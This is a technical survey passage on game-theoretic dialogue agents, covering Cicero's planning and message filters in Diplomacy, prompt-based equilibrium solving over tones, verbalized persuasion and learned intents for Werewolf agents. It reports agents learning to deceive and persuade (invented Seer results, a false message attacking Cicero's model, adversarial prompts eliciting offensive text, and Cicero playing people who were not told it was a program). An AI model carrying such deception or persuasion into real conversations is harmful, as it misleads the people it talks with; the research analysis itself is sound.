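With a large λ, piKL nearly reproduces the anchor. As λ approaches 0, it becomes an ordinary regret-minimising algorithm related to CFR. At intermediate values, it can predict people well and play well. In experiments on Diplomacy without messages, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) found that piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders as accurately as pure imitation and scored much higher.

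Since the other players are also choosing, piKL runs for many rounds. In each round it computes every player's best policy against the averages from earlier rounds, then updates the averages. These converge to an equilibrium of a modified game that penalises players for unusual behaviour, not of Diplomacy itself.

Cicero uses a version of the algorithm from *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) that draws λ at random each round. Its six basic values of λ range from 0.001 to 0.3, which covers both opponents who behave much as the conversation suggests and opponents who mostly follow their own interests. Conversations are private, so Cicero runs the algorithm separately with each of the other six players. Otherwise, France's predicted orders might depend on something that only Italy and Austria had discussed.

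Finally, Cicero picks its own orders as a best response to all these predictions, with a slight preference for orders that fit its conversations:

$$a_i^* = \arg\max_{a_i} \left[ u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a_i) \right], \quad \lambda = 0.003.$$

In the Norway example, the false message gives Belgium a bonus of 0.003 × log(0.85/0.15), or about 0.005. Norway's advantage of 0.05 is ten times larger, so Cicero would still go to Norway.

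### How an opponent's message affects the plan

Incoming messages affect Cicero's choice of orders only by changing the anchor policies. In one of Bakhtin and colleagues' demonstrations, Cicero plays France in a war with England and offers a truce. If England agrees to leave the Channel in return for the French fleet backing off, Cicero predicts with 85% probability that the English fleet will retreat, and it withdraws its own. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability and keeps fighting. If England agrees but also asks France to vacate Kiel and Holland, Cicero pulls back its fleet but keeps its armies in both places, since moving them would leave it too exposed.

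Cicero has no separate lie detector. If a neighbour promises to retreat when staying would benefit it much more, piKL lowers the predicted chance of a retreat. This correction is weaker when the promised move would also have suited the liar. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) later introduced a detector for deceptive proposals that uses Cicero's own estimates of how good positions are.

The anchor policy also affects which orders Cicero considers. For each player, Cicero collects 30 sets of orders from the anchor policy and 30 from a policy that ignores conversations, then keeps the 35 that are most likely under the anchor. In principle, a message could lower the anchor's probability for a good set of orders enough to exclude it, and piKL couldn't add it back.

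Brown and colleagues used the model that assigned intents to messages to prepare the training data, but left it out of the finished program. The anchor model therefore receives the full text of each incoming message, and two messages with the same intent can lead to different predictions if their wording differs. Each turn, Cicero approximately solves a game whose moves are orders on the board, not messages or intents to communicate, and conversation affects only the starting point. As a result, the design provides no figure for exploitability over intents, where an opponent would choose messages from a list.

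### Self-play without conversations

Planning also requires an estimate of how good a position is. Cicero's estimate comes from self-play, in which a program improves by playing many games against itself. In two-player zero-sum games, self-play can find strategies that no opponent beats on average, but in Diplomacy it can settle on conventions that work among copies of the program and make no sense to human allies. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore used a variant of piKL to keep the self-play policy close to human play.

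The players in these training games exchanged no messages, because simulating conversations would have taken an enormous amount of computation. Orders from human games served as an indirect substitute. When Germany supports a French army into the Ruhr, it has often arranged this with France beforehand, so their orders match even if the conversation is missing from the data. The team trained the policy to predict all seven players' orders together, which preserves these patterns. Against six opponents that coordinated their orders, the resulting position estimates helped an agent score 55%, compared with 47% for estimates from an earlier method that treated players as independent. In a population of agents that didn't coordinate, the new estimates led to a lower score than the earlier ones, 22% compared with 26%.

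This captures the usual results of human negotiation but not the effect of any particular message. Two positions with the same board and recent orders get the same value, even if Cicero has a loyal ally in the first and has just insulted all the other players in the second. Self-play also never exposed Cicero to an opponent that was learning which messages to send it.

### Filtering the messages

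Even with intents, the generator produced many bad messages, so Cicero puts each one through a series of filters. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense. The team trained them to tell real messages from deliberately damaged ones, such as ones with country names swapped. On 362 expert-annotated messages, the classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense. During the league games, they rejected 53% of the generator's messages.

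Another filter checks whether a message matches its intent. Cicero estimates the probability of its own planned orders with and without the message in the conversation, and drops the message if including it lowers that probability by more than a small threshold. Like the round trip that $r(h, z)$ measures, this check can miss errors shared by the model that writes the message and the model that checks it, and in Cicero both learned from the same human games.

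The filter caught 13 of the 20 mismatches (65%) in a set of 1,013 messages. With so few mismatches, catching a few more or fewer would have changed the percentage a lot. The filter also removed around 240 of the other messages (24%), so only about one rejection in twenty was a mismatch. These extra rejections may be less harmful than they sound. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed the filter's work in five further games agreed that most of the rejected messages didn't clearly contradict the plan, but thought the conversation was better without them.

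The value filter targets messages that are accurate but unwise, such as truthfully telling a player that they are about to be attacked. Cicero generates eight candidate messages and, for each one, predicts how the recipient would respond on the board and how much its own planned orders would then be worth. If the best and worst candidates differ enough in value, it discards the bottom three and picks at random from the rest. The threshold was set to trigger this about 15% of the time. In a test on 127 scenarios, experts who had a preference chose the accepted message over the rejected one 62% of the time (chance would be 50%).

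All eight candidates express the same intent, so the value filter helps only if messages with the same intent can differ in strategic value. The experts' preference is modest evidence that they do. But the filter was a practical fix for the generator's output, and Cicero has no equivalent way to classify such differences in other players' messages.

### Forty games against people

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It sent 5,277 messages, and its 82 opponents weren't told that one of the players was a program. Its mean score was 25.8%, which is 1.8 times the 14.3% that equally good players would average. The other six players in each game shared the remaining 74.2%, so the opponents' mean score was 12.4%.

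Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five. It came tenth of 83 overall, but six of the nine people above it had played only one game. Nobody said during a game that they suspected they were playing against a program, although one person did afterwards.

It is harder to tell how much of this success came from conversation. Brown and colleagues counted how often Cicero and another player successfully supported each other's moves. This happened 2.6 times per game with Cicero's actual orders, and would have happened about 2.1 times with the orders it would have given before each turn's conversation. Its human opponents managed 3.5. Talking evidently helped Cicero coordinate, but it still coordinated less well than people do. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) later found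 that Cicero won most games against people, though it persuaded and deceived them less than they did each other.

Later work on Diplomacy has relied less on special-purpose training. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a language model to choose orders and compared it with Cicero in games without messages. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play the full game, including conversations, without Diplomacy training.

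### Why the intents contain only moves

Bakhtin and colleagues considered richer intents, which could have made a message focus on some of the planned orders, discuss a third player's orders or take a particular tone. They left these out because such intents are harder to label in human messages, harder for the planner to choose between and more likely to give the language model combinations that weren't in its training data.

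Tone illustrates all of these problems. A player's orders give some evidence of what a message proposed, but nothing on the board shows whether the message was warm or curt. The planner would also need a point value for warmth, and its position estimates don't take conversations into account. A combination such as a warm tone and an invasion may be rare in human games, which would leave the generator few examples to imitate. The team had already seen a similar problem with honest intents. When Cicero planned an attack, its intent could be unlike those in the training data, because people seldom announce their attacks to the victim.

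These choices left gaps that the team acknowledged. Cicero judges conversation only by its effect on the current turn's orders, so it can't plan to build trust now and use it five turns later. The generator can ask a question, explain a move or reveal a secret, as people do in the games it imitates, but the planner can't request any of these because an intent can't express them. Cicero also sometimes contradicted itself. In one test game, it asked Italy to move to Venice but later objected to the move, and Italy complained. The team suspected that short time limits helped such mistakes go unnoticed, and suggested that slower games would be a harder test.

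### A good score and an exploitable player

Cicero scored 25.8% against 82 people, most of whom played it only a few times and didn't know it was a program. They had little chance to look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly, so the league games provide almost no evidence about Cicero's exploitability.

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), which shares some authors with Cicero, had already measured the two separately. It introduced SearchBot, which plays Diplomacy without messages and scored 26.6% against people, close to Cicero's later result. To test SearchBot's exploitability, the team wanted to train an opponent to beat it, but SearchBot took at least a minute per turn. That was too slow for training, so they used a faster imitation of it. One opponent trained this way scored at least 42% against six copies of the imitation, almost three times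 an equal share. SearchBot itself was almost certainly harder to exploit. When two leading human players took turns facing six copies of it, they averaged only 5.7% over 35 games.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) trained an exploiter directly against a search agent in a two-player version of the game. Tests like these give lower bounds on exploitability, since a better exploiter might win more. A low figure is also less reassuring with seven players than in a two-player zero-sum game. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) points out that a group of agents could follow a fixed script and gang up on anyone who departs from it. Such a group would be hard to exploit without being good at Diplomacy.

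Neither the paper on Cicero nor its supplement reports an opponent trained to beat Cicero. The supplement does contain weaker evidence, such as the false message from Russia, a free-text attack that works on the imitation model. Brown and colleagues state that Cicero's planning "eliminates this weakness", which is plausible for that kind of message, but they give no success rate over a larger set of attacks. They also found that adversarial prompts could easily make the dialogue model produce offensive language, though this failure of the generator doesn't necessarily lower Cicero's score.

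The most informative evidence comes from games between programs, in which one agent faced six copies of another. The imitation agents in these games can talk but don't plan. With seven players, an equal share is again 14.3%.

| Single agent | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six copies of Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
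| Cicero sending no messages | 13.7% | not reported |
| Cicero sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| The same, without intents or filters | 52.0% | not reported |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |

In human games, people who exchange many friendly messages tend to treat each other well. The imitation agents had learned to respond to the number of messages, a weakness that a list of planned moves wouldn't reveal. Sending more messages raised Cicero's score from 32.0% to 50.4%. Removing the intents and filters didn't lower the score, apparently because it let even more messages through. Brown and colleagues conclude that such opponents are a poor test of message content. They didn't repeat the comparison with people, so the evidence that intents improve Cicero's play, as opposed to its messages, is indirect.

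Writing more had little effect on Cicero itself. The talkative version scored 15.7% against six ordinary copies, with a standard error of 1.2 points, so the difference from an equal share of 14.3% could be chance. This suggests that planning protects Cicero from this tactic. But the talkative agent followed a fixed rule about when to write and didn't search for the messages that would work best on Cicero.

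## Tones and argument styles as moves for an equilibrium solver

Cicero's designers left tone out of its intents, partly because they had no labels for it and their planner couldn't put a value on it. In 2024, Gemp and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided both problems. Their system adds a line such as "Use a calm tone" to the prompt before the language model writes, so old messages need no labels. Another call to a language model scores the finished conversation, which gives each tone a value. A standard equilibrium solver can then work out how often a player should be calm or assertive, much as it would work out how often to bluff in poker.

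### Why the moves are instructions

In this design, the intent is the instruction. Gemp and colleagues considered two other kinds of move. If every possible message were a move, the solver would have to search for the best string of words at each point in the conversation, without using the model's ability to write sensible replies. Alternatively, a move could be a setting of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A game with finitely many moves always has an equilibrium if players may randomise, but a game over a neural network's weights may have none. Weights are also hard to interpret, unlike an instruction such as "assertive".

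A language model usually picks its words partly at random, but with the same prompt and the same random seed (a number that fixes the random choices) it always writes the same text. Gemp and colleagues therefore treat writing as a chance event, like dealing a card. Chance picks one of $K$ seeds with equal probability, and the message is

$$m = \text{LLM}(h, x_i, z, k), \qquad k \sim \text{Uniform}\{1, \dots, K\},$$

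where $h$ is the conversation so far, $x_i$ is what player $i$ privately knows, $z$ is the instruction and $k$ is the seed. Each instruction therefore has at most $K$ wordings at any given point.

### A tree with sixteen endings

In the fruit-trading game, Bob has one apple, worth 10 to him, and two bananas, worth 5 each. Suzy has her own fruit and valuations. Suppose each sends one message, the only tones are calm and assertive, and there are two seeds.

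The tree starts with a chance event that deals the fruit. Bob then picks one of two tones, chance picks one of two seeds, and the model writes his message, so there are four branches, each with its own text. Suzy reads the text and picks one of two tones, and chance picks one of two seeds for her reply. That makes 4 × 4 = 16 complete conversations for each deal of the fruit. A language model reads each conversation and assigns both players a payoff.

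Bob's message is public, but the tone line in his prompt, his fruit and his valuations are private. Suppose "calm" with the second seed and "assertive" with the first both produce "One apple for two bananas?" Suzy can't tell from this message which tone Bob chose. For a given hand of her own fruit, she then has three information sets, one for each distinct message.

Long messages seldom match word for word, though. If the solver keeps a separate entry for each exact text, nearly every message in the tree will have come from only one tone. Suzy's strategy can then respond as if she knew the tone, even though a person reading the same message might not be able to tell. More seeds would make repeated texts more likely, but would also make the tree grow quickly. With four tones and two messages from each player, two seeds give 8⁴ = 4,096 endings per deal, and ten seeds give 40⁴, or 2.56 million.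 Gemp and colleagues list the cost of so many calls to a language model among the main limitations of their method.

### Days, tones and styles of argument

The experiments cover three kinds of conversation. When two people schedule a meeting, the instructions are days of the week. When they trade fruit, the instructions are tones: calm, assertive, submissive and "any", which leaves the tone to the model. In a debate, the instructions are Aristotle's three means of persuasion: logos (reasoning), ethos (the speaker's character) and pathos (emotion). A language model extended short lists of example names, private information and opening scenarios to produce many games of each kind.

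Naming a day is close to a speech act because it amounts to a proposal. A tone sets only the manner of speaking and leaves what to offer and accept to the model. In one of the published fruit trades, Alina and Elroy have the same fruit and the same valuations, with a banana worth 5 and a kiwi worth 1. Elroy agrees to give Alina a banana for two kiwis, a net loss of 3 for him. The solver can use a tone less often if that tone tends to lead to trades like this, but it has no move for refusing a bad offer.

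### Recovering the instruction from the text

An instruction is useful as a move only if it changes what the model writes. Gemp and colleagues tested this by giving debate messages to a language model and asking which instruction most likely produced each one. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The test goes from intent to message and back, which is what $r(h, z)$ measures.

| Prompt | Logos | Ethos | Pathos | All messages |
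|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without definitions of the three terms (80 messages) | 88% | 32% | 47% | 59% |
| With definitions (100 messages) | 98% | 56% | 61% | 75% |

When given definitions, the model recovered the instruction in 75 of 100 cases, although it did much better on logos than on the other two argument styles. The same model, PaLM 2 S, wrote and judged the messages, so the check can miss errors common to both steps. The larger PaLM 2 L did worse, recovering the instruction in 47% of cases for debate, 43% for tones in fruit trading and 26% for days of the week. It recovered "submissive" in only 17% of cases.

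Gemp and colleagues argue that a low rate isn't necessarily a failure, because a stern message and a terse one may have the same wording, and people can't always infer each other's intentions from what they say. This is a fair point about hidden information, but two instructions that produce the same texts with the same probabilities are the same move under different names. If no instruction affects the conversation, every strategy earns the same payoff and has a NashConv of 0. A low NashConv is therefore informative only if the choice of instruction affects the outcome.

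### Payoffs from a language model

The payoffs add another source of error. For a fruit trade, the scoring model lists what each player gives and receives, then adds up the values. It scored Alina and Elroy's trade correctly, at +3 for her and −3 for him. In another conversation, John offers three kiwis for an apple, and a different Elroy replies by asking for four. They haven't reached a deal, so both payoffs should be 0. The scoring model's output states that there is no agreement, but then scores a trade that never happened, in which Elroy gives six kiwis for four blueberries, as −2 for him. Even that score is wrong for the made-up trade, because a blueberry is worth 3 to Elroy and a kiwi 1, which gives him 12 − 6 = 6. The model apparently used John's valuation of blueberries.

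Gemp and colleagues noticed this kind of mistake more than once: the scoring model treated a final counter-offer as a completed deal. Such errors could affect the strategies as well as the scores. CFR favours whatever raises the assigned payoff, so if the scoring model more often credited assertive messages with good deals that were never made, the solver would favour an assertive tone.

### What the low NashConv values cover

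Gemp and colleagues ran the CFR solver from OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games and algorithms, on 200 generated games in each domain. The average results were:

| Domain | Instructions | NashConv | CFR gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | logos, ethos, pathos | 0.024 | 0.106 |
| Scheduling a meeting | days of the week | 0.010 | 0.037 |
| Trading fruit | tones | 0.009 | 0.038 |

The CFR gain is how much one player earns by switching from "any" to the solver's strategy while the other player stays with "any". The payoff scale affects both columns, so comparing the two figures within a row is safer than comparing rows. An earlier version of the paper, *States as Strings as Strategies*, scored meetings from 0 to 20 and reported a NashConv of 0.417 and a gain of 1.596 over 67 games. Its debate figures are identical to the later ones, but it gives the number of debates as 328.

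That comparison favours the solver. If two unguided players debate, either can gain 0.106 on average by switching to the CFR strategy, and a best response would gain at least as much. The unguided pair's NashConv is therefore at least 0.106, more than four times the 0.024 for the solved strategies. By the same reasoning, the ratio is at least 3.7 for meetings and 4.2 for fruit. The solved strategies' low NashConv was not guaranteed, because outside two-player zero-sum games CFR's average play is only certain to approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a weaker condition in which the players' choices may depend on each other and no player gains by committing to a fixed strategy beforehand.

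But these values cover much less than the free-text game. Write $C$ for the list of instructions, $\Sigma_i(C)$ for the strategies that choose from this list at every information set, and $\hat{u}_i$ for the average payoff that the scoring model assigns over the sampled replies. The measured quantity is

$$\text{NashConv}_C(\sigma) = \sum_i \left[ \max_{\sigma_i' \in \Sigma_i(C)} \hat{u}_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) - \hat{u}_i(\sigma) \right].$$

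The maximum covers only the listed instructions. A debater can switch from logos to pathos, but can't tell jokes or threaten to walk out unless the model happens to write that in response to a listed instruction.

The averages in $\hat{u}_i$ cover only the sampled replies, and a deviating player can't choose which of those replies to send. If the two sampled wordings for "assertive" earn 0.6 and 0.4, the instruction earns 0.5 in this game. An opponent who wrote its own messages could send the better wording every time and earn 0.6, or look for another that earns more.

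Finally, the scoring model assigns the payoffs, so a pair of strategies can have a NashConv near 0 even when one trader could get more fruit by deviating. Even with perfect scoring, a low NashConv wouldn't protect a trader from losses, because fruit trading isn't zero-sum in general.

### From solved games to new conversations

CFR's solution is a table of instructions for conversations in the tree, with no entry for a message that the model didn't produce during sampling. To choose instructions in new conversations, Gemp and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate the solver. They solved 200 games with ten iterations of CFR each and used T5, an older language model, to turn each information set into a list of 768 numbers. The network learned to use these numbers to predict the solver's probability for each instruction.

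Gemp and colleagues tested the result with a game in which each of two players picks a negotiator, either the language model guided by the network or the same model without guidance. The chosen models then hold the conversation. In the approximate equilibrium, players picked the guided model about 76% of the time for trading fruit but only about 44% for scheduling meetings. The researchers suspect that the T5 numbers contain useful information about a conversation's tone but little about which day is best.

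A larger percentage here doesn't imply that the guided model earns more, although *States as Strings as Strategies* treats it as a sign that it does. In a Nash equilibrium where a player mixes two options, both earn the same against the other player's mixture, however often the player chooses each. The test also used conversations between language models, so it doesn't show how the network would respond to a person who writes in an unusual way. The NashConv figures describe CFR's tables, not the network.

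### Adding "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic"

The team added instructions to the list using prompt-space response oracles, a version of PSRO whose policies are instructions. In fruit trading, the program started with the four tones above. It found an approximate equilibrium mixture of tones with replicator dynamics, an algorithm from evolutionary game theory that increases a tone's share of the mixture when its payoff is above average.

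Next, the program looks for a new tone that does well against this mixture. In one search method that Gemp and colleagues describe, the program ranks the current tones from worst to best and prompts a language model to continue the list with better ones. It tries these candidates against the mixture and keeps the highest-scoring one. Another method prompts the model for new categories of instruction, since tone may not be the most useful thing to vary.

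"Submissive" had the largest share of the first equilibrium. Gemp and colleagues suggest that pleading works on language models because the models learned from human text, in which people appeal to each other's sense of fairness. That explanation is speculative, especially because PaLM 2 L recovered the "submissive" instruction from the generated text in only 17% of cases, so the tactic may not look submissive to a reader.

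The search then added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic", in that order. Each was an approximate best response to the equilibrium over the tones already on the list. In meeting scheduling, with tones as the moves, the search added "angry", "happy" and "sad".

If "angry" earned more against the first mixture than the tones already in it, the equilibrium over four tones wasn't an equilibrium over five. Adding a tone gives players more ways to deviate, so it can raise the NashConv of a given pair of strategies but can't lower it. Suppose the original equilibrium had a NashConv of 0.009 over four tones, and a player could gain 0.05 by switching to "angry". The same strategies would then have a NashConv of at least 0.05 over five tones.

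How serious this is depends on how much the tones added to a player's payoff. Gemp and colleagues show each tone's share of the equilibrium at every stage and give pseudocode for the search in their appendix, but they don't report the payoff gain from any of the three tones, so the gains could be large or close to zero.

An added tone may not have been an improvement. Read literally, the pseudocode returns the best new candidate, and the run stops once each player's candidate is already on the list, without checking at either step that the candidate earns more than the current equilibrium. The program also picks the highest of several estimated scores, which tends to favour candidates whose scores were too high by chance. The later equilibria offer some indirect evidence for the new tones. In the earlier version of the paper, the fruit-trading equilibrium shifted towards "assertive", "angry"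 and "enthusiastic", which would be surprising if the new tones were clearly worse than the old ones.

Equilibrium tones also aren't necessarily good for the players who use them. For comparison, the team computed the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over having no deal. In the fruit-trading game, this solution favoured "calm". Both traders might do better by staying calm, even though each has a reason to become more forceful.

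### Later work on games over prompts

All these results come from PaLM 2, which Google released in 2023. A current model might follow an instruction such as "submissive" more closely. That would make the moves more distinct, but could also increase what a player gains by switching between them. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) holds each player's language model fixed and defines an equilibrium as a pair of prompts, one for an attacker and one for a defender, such that neither player gains by changing only its own prompt. Replacing a model can therefore destroy the equilibrium even if both prompts stay the same.

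The most direct extension comes from Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*. They study games in which, unlike in cheap talk, a sender publicly commits to a rule for what it will reveal. In their main example, a professor writes recommendation letters to an employer. Suppose that a third of the students are strong and that the professor wants all of them hired. The employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student, loses 1 from hiring a weak one and gets 0 otherwise. If the professor recommends every strong student and a fraction $q$ of the weak ones, the employer will follow the recommendations only if

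$$\frac{1}{3} \times 1 - \frac{2}{3} \times q \geq 0,$$

so $q$ can be at most one half. The professor can then get two thirds of the students hired, although only a third are strong.

In the classic version, the recommendation letter is just a yes or a no. Li and colleagues use language models to write and read full letters, and the solver adjusts prompts that control features such as how much detail the letter gives about the student. They extend prompt-space response oracles to multistage conversations and guarantee that the method converges to an equilibrium. The strategies are still prompts, which they chose partly because the space of possible letters is too large to search directly.

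Other researchers have changed what the solver searches over. In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025), each round of PSRO is a cycle of argument, counterargument and adjustment towards a consensus. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) replaces prompts with programs that a language model writes. A program's code determines its moves, whereas the effect of a prompt such as "Use a calm tone" depends on the model that receives it.

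More recent evidence comes from GLEE, a competition in which agents bargain, negotiate and persuade against a shared pool of human and AI opponents. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes an agent that uses a classical solver to choose numbers, such as prices, and a language model to write the accompanying messages. The solvers were fairly easy to build. The main difficulty was that opponents violated the solvers' assumptions, and equilibrium-based strategies sometimes failed against them. Modelling each opponent, adding guardrails and changing the messages' rhetoric reduced some of these failures but created new trade-offs.

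## Intents learned by clustering what a model says

A hand-written list of intents leaves out any strategy that its author didn't think of. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, illustrate the problem with Rock-Paper-Scissors-Spock-Lizard, a game in which each of five moves beats two others and loses to two. A player who knows only rock, paper and scissors will settle on playing each a third of the time, which no opponent can beat on average using the same three moves. But of these moves, Spock beats rock and scissors and loses only to paper. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the player loses an average of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 per round to an opponent who always plays Spock, and solving the three-move game more accurately wouldn't reduce this loss.

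The alternative is to let a program find the intents in a large collection of messages. This requires a way to decide which messages count as the same move. Researchers have tried grouping messages by their content and by what happens after someone sends them.

### Codes from negotiation transcripts

Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, learned intents for Deal or No Deal, the task in which two agents divide books, hats and balls. Their program gives each message one of 50 numbered codes, with a separate set of codes for each collection of items. Nobody tells the program what the codes mean. It has to predict how the conversation continues using only the codes of the messages so far, without their words. For message $m_t$, it tries all 50 codes and keeps

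$$z_t^* = \arg\max_z \left[\log p(m_{t+1}, d_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}, z) + \log p(z \mid m_t)\right],$$

where $d_t$ is the deal that the two sides would probably reach if they stopped talking after $m_t$. The first term favours codes that predict the next message and the deal. The second favours codes that the program can recognise from the message itself. The program then adjusts its predictions to fit the chosen codes and repeats the process.

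As a result, messages that lead to the same bargain tend to share a code even if their words differ. With two books, one hat and two balls available, one code produced both "i can give you the hat and 1 ball" and "i would like the books and a ball". Both proposals leave the speaker with two books and one ball. In a comparison model that skipped this stage of training, one code produced both the same offer of the hat and a demand for the hat. Even with this stage, more than one code could express the same deal, since a second code also produced requests for the books and one ball.

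In conversations between programs, the model with the better codes averaged 6.75 against a word-by-word model, which averaged 5.33 against a copy of itself. The comparison model averaged 4.68, so badly chosen codes did worse than no codes. Against people, the model with the better codes averaged 5.42, only slightly more than the word-by-word model's 5.30. This lead was larger (7.45 to 6.99) when both models also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation.

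Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, instead fitted codes to the wording of the message itself. Each code has to contain enough information for the generator to reconstruct what a person wrote. On Deal or No Deal, a code consisted of ten numbers from 1 to 20, which allows 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, possible codes. Reinforcement learning then changed how the program chose codes but did not change the generator. The trained program scored 7.27 against a simulated partner and used 202 different messages. A program trained to choose words instead of codes scored slightly higher, 7.61, with only five different messages, because it had learned that repeatedly insisting on the hat and a ball made the simulated partner give in.

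These codes are better suited to training a speaker than to analyzing a game. There are too many for a solver to list. In Zhao and colleagues' best versions, the program also picks a code from the conversation before it writes the message, and it has no way to assign a code to a message that somebody else wrote.

### Clusters of statements in Werewolf

Xu and colleagues combined a learned list of intents with an equilibrium solver. In their version of the party game Werewolf, two of seven players are secretly Werewolves, who know each other. The others are a Seer, a Doctor and three Villagers, and each knows only their own role. Every night, the Werewolves choose a player to kill, the Seer learns whether one player is a Werewolf, and the Doctor protects one player. Every day, the survivors each make one statement in a fixed order and then vote to eliminate someone. The village side wins when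 both Werewolves are gone, and the Werewolves win when they make up half the surviving players. Players already choose their votes and night actions from short lists, so only the statements need intents.

The first step is to collect statements by having a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, play all seven roles in 1,000 games. The model would otherwise often repeat the same few ideas, so the program prompts it three times per turn, each time for a statement that is "strategically different from existing ones". The program then picks one of the three at random for the player to say.

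Next, an embedding model from OpenAI turns each statement $m$ into a vector $e(m)$ of 1,536 numbers. Embedding models place texts with related content close together. The k-means algorithm then divides the vectors into $k$ clusters. It starts with $k$ centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Each cluster becomes an intent, and the parser is

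$$P(m) = \arg\min_j \lVert e(m) - c_j \rVert,$$

where $c_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$. The conversation so far, $h$, doesn't appear in this formula, so "I agree with player_1" gets the same intent whether player_1 has just accused someone or defended them.

The lists are very short. Xu and colleagues' appendix gives three clusters for Werewolves and two for each of the other roles in the first iteration. Each later iteration adds one cluster per role, so by the third, Werewolves have five and the other roles have four each.

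### Solving the game and retraining the model

Xu and colleagues replace statements with clusters and solve the resulting abstract game with Deep CFR, a version of CFR that estimates regrets with a neural network instead of storing them in a table. The game is still too large to search fully, so the program plays out complete games, searches a few moves ahead from each point and plays the rest with its earlier strategy. Werewolf has seven players with separate rewards, including small bonuses for surviving and for voting correctly, so CFR's guarantee for two-player zero-sum games doesn't apply. The resulting strategies may be good without being close to an equilibrium.

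Each role has its own clusters, so the abstract game has to specify what the other players observe when someone speaks. If they see which role's cluster a statement came from, they learn the speaker's role, the same problem as with the "truth" and "lie" labels in the coin game. If they see only a cluster number, "strategy 2" means one thing from a Seer and something unrelated from a Werewolf. If they see nothing, statements can't influence the vote. Xu and colleagues write that the state of the abstract game includes the history of strategies, but the observation vector in their appendix covers deaths, votes and secret actions, with no entry for statements. They don't explain how they handled what players observe of each other's statements.

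The program then uses the solved strategy to retrain the language model. For each turn in the collected games, it looks up the regret of the cluster that each of the three candidate statements belongs to. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, makes the model more likely to write the preferred statement. Two candidates from the same cluster have the same regret, so this training can't teach the model which wording of a strategy works better.

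Xu and colleagues describe the statement with the lower regret as the preferred one. But a higher regret means that the move would have earned more, so this rule would favour the worse statements. The retrained models improved, which suggests that the description contains an error or uses a reversed sign convention.

Finally, the retrained model plays another 1,000 games, and the program clusters its statements again with one more cluster per role. In the first iteration, the Werewolf clusters were hiding one's role, pretending to be the Seer or Doctor, and accidentally admitting to being a Werewolf. The admissions later disappeared, and new clusters contained invented Seer results and defences of the other Werewolf. The Seer at first either kept quiet or revealed its role. By the third iteration, it also accused players directly and asked the whole village to vote together. Because the procedure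 always adds clusters, the evidence of progress is their content rather than their number.

### Win rates

Xu and colleagues tested each agent in 100 games on each side. The opponent was always their agent from the third iteration:

| Agent | Win rate as Werewolves | Win rate as Villagers |
|---|---|---|
| First iteration | 0.54 ± 0.13 | 0.18 ± 0.09 |
| Second iteration | 0.63 ± 0.09 | 0.23 ± 0.12 |
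| Third iteration | 0.73 ± 0.11 | 0.27 ± 0.11 |
| ReAct (prompting only) | 0.58 ± 0.15 | 0.16 ± 0.06 |
| ReCon (prompting only) | 0.60 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Cicero-like agent | 0.66 ± 0.06 | 0.21 ± 0.04 |
| Strategic Language Agent | 0.69 ± 0.12 | 0.25 ± 0.08 |

"Villagers" here means the whole village side. The third-iteration agent's two figures add up to 1 because it was playing against itself, so 0.73 mostly reflects how much the rules favour Werewolves.

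The Cicero-like agent has a fixed list of acts, such as "claim to be a Seer", "target player_0" and "do not reveal role". Reinforcement learning trains it to choose an act, and a language model writes the statement. Xu and colleagues report 13 acts but list only 11. The listed acts include targeting five of the seven players, so the missing two are probably targeting the other two players. No act covers defending a teammate or calling for a coordinated vote, though the learned clusters eventually covered both. The agent borrows Cicero's separation of planning from writing, but it has no equivalent of piKL, and its intents are speech acts instead of planned moves.

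The Cicero-like agent, which used this short, incomplete list, did better on both sides than the first-iteration agent, which used the learned one. As Werewolves, the first-iteration agent also did worse than the two agents that relied on prompting alone. The learned list did better than the short one on both sides only in the third iteration.

Xu and colleagues don't say what their error bars measure. If the 100 games are independent, the standard error of the difference between win rates $p$ and $q$ is

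$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100} + \frac{q(1-q)}{100}}.$$

For the Werewolves' rise from 0.54 to 0.73, this gives a standard error of 0.067. The rise is almost three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The Villagers' rise of 0.09 is only about one and a half standard errors. The third-iteration agent's leads over the Cicero-like agent, 0.07 and 0.06, are each about one standard error and could easily be luck. Even a real lead wouldn't show that learned intents are better than hand-written ones, because the two agents also differ in how they learned a strategy and in whether the language model was trained further.

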